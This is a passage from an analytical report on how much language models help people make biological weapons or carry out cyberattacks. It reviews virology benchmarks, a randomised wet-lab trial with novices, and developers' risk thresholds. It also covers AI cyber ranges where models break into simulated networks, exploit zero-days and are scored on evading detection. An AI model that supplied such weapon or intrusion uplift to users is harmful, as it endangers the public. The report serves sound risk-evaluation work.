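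Brent and McKelvey call these capabilities "elements of success". In the first version of their paper, they say that the capabilities include acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, and that models can describe them in words. They tested this in conversations with three models from 2024, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from made-to-order DNA. The conversations are evidence that the instructions were good, but they don't show whether a novice could follow them.

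Brent and McKelvey cite Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack, as evidence that untrained people can follow instructions. Breivik had no real scientific training, but he used information from the internet to obtain what he needed, carry out difficult chemical syntheses, deal with unexpected problems and assemble a working device. Brent and McKelvey consider this work easily more complex than the laboratory operations used with animal viruses.

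The case refutes the strongest version of the tacit knowledge thesis, that nobody can learn a dangerous technical craft without a teacher. It also shows that a patient person can complete every stage alone and without a language model. But it is a single case, selected because it succeeded, so it provides little evidence about how often such people fail.

A biological agent can die, weaken or become contaminated at any stage, often without visible signs, so making one may be less predictable than making explosives even if it takes fewer steps. Aum offers a rough comparison, since the same organisation made a working chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. Breivik had advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained an agent or the means to make one.

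SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, has tried to test practical knowledge more directly. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues from results like these that AI could widen the pool of skilled people, which the need for long training had kept small. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Richard Moulange for 80,000 Hours, writes that the reassurance people took from the need for tacit knowledge has been justified so far but "is crumbling".

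The results undermine the idea that troubleshooting can't be put into words, since models could hardly answer such questions if that were true. But a written test measures only what people can write down, so the results can't show how much of the skill people can't describe.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that definitions like Brent and McKelvey's cover only the tacit knowledge that people can express when they work together. She also argues that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is wrong, a problem Hindustan Times calls the paradox of uplift. This second objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes, but her point that local conditions force people to experiment would hold even if models made no mistakes.

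Much of the dispute is about whether a model is more like the instructions sent to Stepnogorsk or the scientists who arrived after them. A model can answer questions and respond to a description or photograph of what went wrong, which a document cannot do. But it cannot handle the equipment or notice a mistake that the user fails to report, as a visiting scientist could. A model should therefore help most where users know something has gone wrong and can describe it. The first randomised trial in a wet lab found no significant benefit for novices overall, though it tested models from mid-2025.

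### Seven steps at even odds

Sceptics often argue from the number of things that have to go right. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera imagines a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working. If every step must succeed, the chance of completing the project is

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

Suppose a model raises three of the steps to 90%. The chance becomes

0.9³ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 4.6%.

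The group is now almost six times as likely to succeed, yet it still fails more than 95% of the time. Even perfect help with those three steps would raise its chance of success to only 6.25%. Olvera concludes that improving some steps is not enough while others remain difficult. That is right for a single group, but the change is serious for a society facing a hundred such groups, because the expected number of successes rises from about 0.8 to 4.6.

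The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that a group gets one try at each step and that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Changing these assumptions changes the result a great deal.

| Assumption | Chance without a model | Chance with three steps at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step, all steps independent | 0.8% | 4.6% |
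| Up to three independent tries per step | 39% | 58% |
| Half of groups have a 90% chance at every step, half have 10% | 24% | 24% |
| Specialists raise every step to 80% | 21% | 30% |

Retries make the largest difference, provided that a group can tell which step failed, because repeating a mistake is not an independent attempt. Aum had the money and time to keep trying, but it went ahead after its own test on mice showed no effect. Failure had few consequences for the cult, however. When neighbours complained of a foul smell during the anthrax attempt, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In such cases a model might help most by diagnosing a failure, which the simple calculation leaves out.

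The third row of the table assumes that failures are correlated, so a careful, well-trained group tends to do well at every step and a careless one badly. The average chance of success at each step is still 50%, but the overall chance is about thirty times higher than in Olvera's calculation, and nearly all of it comes from the competent groups. Help with three steps then barely changes the overall chance, because the competent groups did not need it and the others still fail at other steps. A model would matter only if it made weak groups more competent across the whole project, which is roughly what Amodei fears a model could do as a patient coach.

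Dividing the work among specialists also helps, but more people must then keep the secret, and someone has to combine their work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this integration a major obstacle that tests of individual tasks miss. The chain argument is therefore strongest for a lone novice with little time, and much weaker as a general estimate.

### The wish and the means

Most violent people have easier options. Olvera points out that an attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and that bombs, guns and chemical weapons are cheaper and more predictable. AI can also make several of these easier to use, so it won't necessarily make biological weapons more attractive by comparison. According to Bleek, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded from his followers' failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts.

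Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, a microbiologist, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten had the crucial know-how, one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough, which leaves 40 to 70 people.

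Montague's estimate is also a chain calculation and has the same weakness. If people with the know-how tend to work in well-equipped laboratories, he has counted much the same restriction twice, and the true figure could be up to ten times higher. The estimates also give a rough idea of how much advice alone could widen the pool. If a model gave everyone the missing know-how, Montague's figure would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. Sharkey's would roughly triple, because he assumed that about a third of technically capable people could work out the method themselves. Neither increase would include people without a laboratory.

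Few people have both the wish and the means to carry out a biological attack, but this is reassuring only while the means stay scarce. Suppose that one capable person in a million would carry out an attack. Increasing the number of capable people from 10,000 to a million would raise the expected number of attackers from 0.01 to one, even if nobody became more violent. The real increase could be larger if, as Amodei argues, people who now have the skill are less likely than others to want to kill, though Ivins would be an exception if the Justice Department was right about him.

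## How much do language models help people with biological work?

A language model increases the number of people who could make a biological weapon only if it improves what they can do in a laboratory, and most studies have not measured that. Since 2025, researchers have mainly tested models alone, by asking them questions. Fewer studies have compared novices working with and without a model, and only one large trial has had novices do laboratory work. The benefit has been smaller in tests that more closely resemble real laboratory work.

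### Models on their own

The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about failed experiments, was meant to test whether models had practical as well as academic knowledge. Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety (an American non-profit), MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university wrote it with help from virologists. A typical question describes the conditions in which someone has been growing a virus and what has gone wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. According to TIME, when the test appeared in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, while virologists with doctorates averaged about 22% even in their own specialities.

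The experts' score looks very low partly because the marking is strict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question offers between 4 and 10 statements, and the answer has to pick out all the correct ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or a language model.

Suppose that a question has six statements and that each judgement is independent. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶), which is close to the experts' score. At 92%, that rises to about 61% (0.92⁶), close to the score of the best current models. On these assumptions, the models make a little over a third as many errors per statement as the experts do. That is a large advantage, but virologists can know much more than a fifth of their subject and still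 get only about a fifth of the questions right.

The newest score, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, is about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model. That is about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that makes it harder to exploit the question format, so such shortcuts probably explain little of the result. SecureBio switched off OpenAI's usual filters and left out any questions the model refused. The score therefore measures the model's knowledge, and an ordinary user would get less from the model.

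Progress on the virology test seems to have slowed. Hindustan Times reported equally high scores in May 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on one of SecureBio's other biology tests and did worse on two. Over the same months, models kept getting better at simulated cyberattacks. The virology scores may be near the maximum the questions allow, since specialists can disagree about the right answer to a hard question. Or general training may be raising virology skill more slowly than coding skill.

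In all these questions, an expert has already picked out the relevant facts. A person whose experiment has failed must do that alone, often from unclear images and conflicting measurements. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. OpenAI's alternative, BioBasicsBench, came out in November 2026. Its 100 routine tasks give models raw images and instrument readings to interpret. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

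Research also requires judgement about what to do next. OpenAI tried to measure this in June 2026 with a larger benchmark. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a test of work such as reconciling conflicting results and troubleshooting under uncertainty. The benchmark has 750 tasks, and the best model had an exact pass rate of 36.1%, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5, according to LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*. LabCritics also points out that OpenAI built the benchmark, ran it and used it to showcase its own life-science model.

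A much smaller test by an outside company had similar results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence that the scientists had at the time, and asked what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. On average, five agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing or ranking options. None of them met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

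These figures need some caution because each agent attempted each task only once, the criteria count the laboratory's own decision as correct, and Reilly and colleagues work for a company that sells such tasks to AI developers. The company gains if models turn out to need more training. Their follow-up experiment is more revealing than the scores. They took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had. The model then got all five right. The hints added no biology, but whoever wrote them knew which evidence mattered. A skilled biologist can often give a model such a hint, while a novice usually can't. The same model may therefore be much more useful to an expert than to the untrained attacker at the centre of Amodei's argument.

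### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, measured how much models helped novices with written and computing work. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Each worked under only one of the two conditions, and most did a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with models could consult several and compare the answers.

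Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The effect is far larger than RAND or OpenAI found with the models of 2023. Amodei expected that models would soon be much better at supplying missing knowledge, and they are, at least on tasks that require only written answers.

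The evidence that models helped is stronger than the evidence for the exact multiple. All the answers to the written questions came from ten people, everyone knew which condition they were in, and those ten switched between conditions in a fixed order rather than a random one. The overall figure is also evidently not a plain average of the gains on each test, because the largest of those gains was itself about fourfold. However, some choices made a large effect harder to find. In one of the hardest tasks, both groups of participants received the key scientific paper at the start. It's hard to see how the study's flaws could produce a fourfold difference if models were no help.

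The models often did better alone than the people they were helping. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 43.8% when the test came out. A novice who had pasted each question into o3 and copied its reply would probably have scored well above 28%. Hindustan Times compares the novices' score with the much higher scores of the latest models, but this exaggerates the gap because the novices were using models from 2025.

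A simple model of this is that novices follow the machine's answer some of the time and their own judgement otherwise. Suppose that a novice would score 10% alone and the model 44%. If the novice follows the model on a fraction *f* of the questions, and does so without knowing which answers are right, the expected score is

44*f* + 10(1 − *f*).

This comes to 28% when *f* is about 0.53, so the novices did about as well as people would if they followed the model on half of the questions. Real participants presumably also lost points by asking poor questions or by pushing a model to change a correct answer. In each case, the model's own score overstates what the person can achieve with it.

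Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that people are still learning to use models. If so, uplift could grow without better models, as users learn when to trust them. But this helps most on a written test, where a person can submit the model's answer unchanged. In a laboratory, a person still has to notice that the cells look wrong, describe them accurately and carry out the advice.

### Novices at the bench

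The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well.

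The organisers gave participants safety training but no technical instruction, so participants had to work out how to do each task and which supplies to request. They could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial's conditions are closer to those in Amodei's forecast about unrestrained models than the conditions in RAND's planning exercise were.

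The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), so the trial provides no evidence that models helped people complete all three.

Only nine people succeeded, which is too few to show that models made no difference. Two more successes among the model users would have put that group ahead. The model users' success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

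The trial does rule out the success rates that people had expected. Its planners had assumed 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted 12% and 27%. If the true rate with models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. But the forecasts were too high for both groups, and the ratio between them, 2.25, is still inside the confidence interval. The trial therefore shows that the work was much harder for novices than experts had thought, but it gives weaker evidence about how much a model changes their chances.

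This bears on Amodei's statement that models in mid-2025 might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The participants could use Claude Opus 4, which was released after those measurements. The main result is consistent with a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% in a supplied laboratory would still leave more than 85% of novices failing.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and personal ability. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right). They estimated an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For finishing the core tasks, the estimated ratio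 was 1.32. These are the best available estimates of how much language models help novices with laboratory work, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, so the results deserve less weight than if they had specified it in advance.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and model users had a higher completion rate than the others on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people advance. Models helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8% of their users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

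Whether getting further matters depends on how long someone will keep trying. With another eight weeks, some participants who ran out of time might have finished, while others would have reached a later step and got stuck there.

The organisers had expected novices to find growing cells hard because laboratories traditionally teach it in person, yet more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. This counts against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Some of what novices lack may be easier to learn from videos, which attackers can already watch, than from text.

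Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it did. Heavy users were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

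The trial was easier than a real attempt in important ways. Participants had a working laboratory and supplies, and they didn't have to work in secret. The organisers had simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could work only in four-hour sessions and couldn't study between them, while a determined person could work longer and study at any time. The success rates therefore don't estimate anyone's chance of making a weapon.

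### Where the novices went wrong

Both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge could cite the null result. Sceptics could say that the models' advice had failed because novices lacked hands-on skill, and others could say that the advice had been bad. To find out which, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back in November 2026 to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on one of the core tasks, in which people had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before doing anything at the bench.

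According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so lab work looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with other options. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the right materials but the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

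The success rate at the bench therefore rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). In the terms of the earlier calculation, where *a* is the chance of having a good enough plan and *b* the chance of carrying it out,

*p* = *a* × *b* = (29/77) × (12/29) ≈ 0.38 × 0.41 ≈ 0.16.

For this task, planning and lab work held people back about equally. Flawless advice could have raised the success rate from 16% to about 41% if everyone else had done as well at the bench as the 29. The others would probably have done worse, because people who plan carefully may also be careful in the lab, and 17 of the 77 never requested any materials. Still, better advice could have made a real difference without any improvement in manual skill. The 41% figure for *b* also assumes a laboratory and supplies, and *b* would be far lower for somebody who had to find both in secret.

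Models should have been very good at the planning step, since all the necessary information was available in text, but Hong and colleagues had already noticed that they often gave wrong answers there. This makes it more plausible that newer models would do better, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They put the questions to newer models but did not run a new trial, so no novices tried the improved answers in the lab, where they might have met other difficulties that the earlier mistakes had hidden. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with models from that year.

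Models have also contributed to physical experiments run by skilled people. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. OpenAI built the test with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains. The test examined what a model can add to research and did not measure how a beginner would have fared. But together with the effect of one-sentence hints in LabBench, the result suggests that a trial of novices may miss much of the help a model could give to a small group with a trained biologist.

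### How developers have used the evidence

In 2025, without waiting for the trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. The developers applied a different standard of proof. They assumed a danger and asked whether they could exclude it, whereas a clinical-style trial tests whether the data contradict the assumption that models make no difference. An interval that runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling can justify both a report of no significant effect and a developer's refusal to call its model safe.

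OpenAI grades the biological and chemical abilities of its models. Under its 2025 rules, "High" meant that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" meant that it could help create dangerous new ones. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI labelled GPT-5 potentially high-risk during internal testing. Researchers had reportedly found that people without advanced training could use it to get answers about biological hazards. Business Today adds that this does not necessarily mean the model could create a weapon. The label was a judgement about what the model could tell people. The first laboratory results came out about half a year after GPT-5's release.

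The grade has not risen since. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 verdict that both of its new models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry. The same models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Thezvi notes that scores fell slightly on the easier biological tests and improved only a little on those for the Critical level. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical grade in biology but isn't confident that they don't. OpenAI defines its thresholds separately for each field, so the two grades aren't directly comparable, but its assessments suggest that the biological danger has grown more slowly than the cyber danger.

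According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4 partly because its own trials, in which novices worked with a model over a longer period, showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. They add that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, for example eight to ten people, which would make any estimate from them very uncertain. Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons. In September 2026 it found that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

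Both companies thus think their models may help with known threats, but not with inventing new ones. A small exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra supports their view about new threats. In OpenAI's account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended requests, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that the model "shows weakness" at thinking up new biological threats. Experts who pressed harder or supplied their own ideas might have got more from it.

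OpenAI has also begun to test whether a model could replace the novice in the laboratory. In a simulation that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of laboratory work by itself, operating the instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, which few would-be attackers could use. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

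## What can language models do in a cyberattack?

A cyberattack on an organisation usually takes several stages. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, lists seven. The attacker studies the target, gains access to a first machine or account, and makes sure that access will survive a restart or a changed password. The attacker then collects passwords and other credentials, uses them to gain higher privileges, and moves from machine to machine until reaching the objective, which is typically control of the network. An attacker may repeat the middle stages many times, because each new machine can hold credentials for the next.

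A model with access to a network can attempt the stages of an intrusion itself, so researchers can test how far it gets without human help.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and then with capture-the-flag tasks. A computer can mark these tasks, because the solver either finds the hidden "flag" or doesn't. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

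The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than four points, so GPT-5.5's lead of under three points is weak evidence that it is better. Both models beat GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%) by more than 16 points, a gap too large to dismiss in the same way.

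Capture-the-flag tasks are easier than real intrusions in that the solver knows somebody has planted a weakness, so it is worth continuing to look. An attacker on a real network doesn't know this and can waste days on a machine that turns out to be useless. Short tasks also can't show whether a model will remember something it learned hours earlier and use it elsewhere.

Early models were weak at tasks that take several steps. In April 2025, the security training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy, one-step challenges, matching the human teams. The humans did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps.

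AISI built its cyber ranges to measure how well models combine steps. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

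Those averages say something about where the model failed. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes 30% of the time must then succeed at each step with probability

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%.

On these assumptions, the seven failed attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they averaged nearly 18, since (10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 17.7. Mythos Preview therefore probably got through the early steps fairly reliably and then got stuck on a few difficult ones. A skilled person helping at those points might have turned several failures into successes.

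AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report on that model and 3 of 10 in the later one. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the two versions of Mythos Preview about 37% of the time, even if they were equally good.

The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it before, so this result makes it more likely that the improvement was real. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had both got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that lead to the industrial equipment. Their failures were poor evidence that models cannot attack that equipment, because neither had reached it.

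By the summer, the best models were doing so well on The Last Ones that it was becoming less useful for comparing them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing best. It adds that a range can't be used to tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

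### What the test networks left out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both start after the attacker has gained access, so a model skips the first stages of an intrusion. AISI says its ranges also lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, so a model could try one approach after another without anyone noticing or shutting it out.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance of an alarm that leads someone to expel the intruder. The chance of getting through all of them is

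0.95³² ≈ 19%.

A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would then finish only about 12%. If the chance of expulsion were 1% per step, it would finish about 43%. Nobody has measured the real chance, which surely differs greatly between a bank with a security team on duty all night and a small manufacturer with none. Speed also matters, because an alarm doesn't help if the attacker finishes before anyone looks at it.

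In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had gained access to them. AISI said it would need ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to tell the strongest models apart.

### A network without a planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports the first results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way through. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

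GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best on The Last Ones, failed in every run. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. According to Mathur, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Evidently, a model can nearly master a weakly defended network and still fail every time on a better defended one.

AISI gave the Astra models only the objective, administrator control of the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6.

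GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is good evidence that it can break this network reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But the runs don't show how many other hardened networks it could break, because they all targeted the same one.

Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. The models were supposed to start outside the network and break into the company's exposed machines first. The set-up error let them reach protected internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about whether models can break into a network from outside, which the earlier ranges didn't test either. AISI plans to test a corrected version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

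The network's machines had automated protection software, but there was no security team, and no human or AI would respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The company was smaller than most real ones, had no actual users and ran everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

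AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports. AISI reasons that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results. This is a sound claim about the models' skill on this kind of network, but their chance of success could be lower against a real company, which might have people watching for intruders.

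Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help. Both can be true because many companies have no capable security team. Haigh adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

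### Unknown flaws in real software

Tests on real software are less artificial than tests on a cyber range. Defenders worry most about "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had ten experts try Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the programs' source code.

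The security firm Irregular went further and asked models to break into current, off-the-shelf products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware in which nobody has planted a weakness or worked out a way in beforehand. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
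|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only predictions, and both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the comparison between difficulty levels, because both models faced the same challenges.

During these tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days. One was in a widely used database system and would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another was in a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past that protection.

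Irregular also ran ten longer scenarios that test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end and recover from its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. This agrees with AISI's findings on Zero Energy, which came from different tests.

The models had hardly improved at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the tasks for finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker would have to evade detection at a defended company, but an undefended range does not test this skill. The Astra models' progress on undefended networks may therefore overstate their progress against well-defended ones. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

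### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at this level.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

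In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra because of how well the model had done in preliminary evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the model's release because of its hacking ability. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, making it the company's first model to reach that level.

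The published evidence fits the second definition better than the first. On Zero Energy, the model was given only an objective, found its own route and used methods that AISI had not seen before. But AISI published that result three months after OpenAI's decision, and the set-up error weakens it. Irregular's tests give mixed evidence on the first definition. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in important software, but it left most of the Medium and Hard challenges and all of the Elite ones unsolved. Much also depends on what counts as "hardened", because Zero Energy was well configured but lacked the staff who would protect a power company or a bank.

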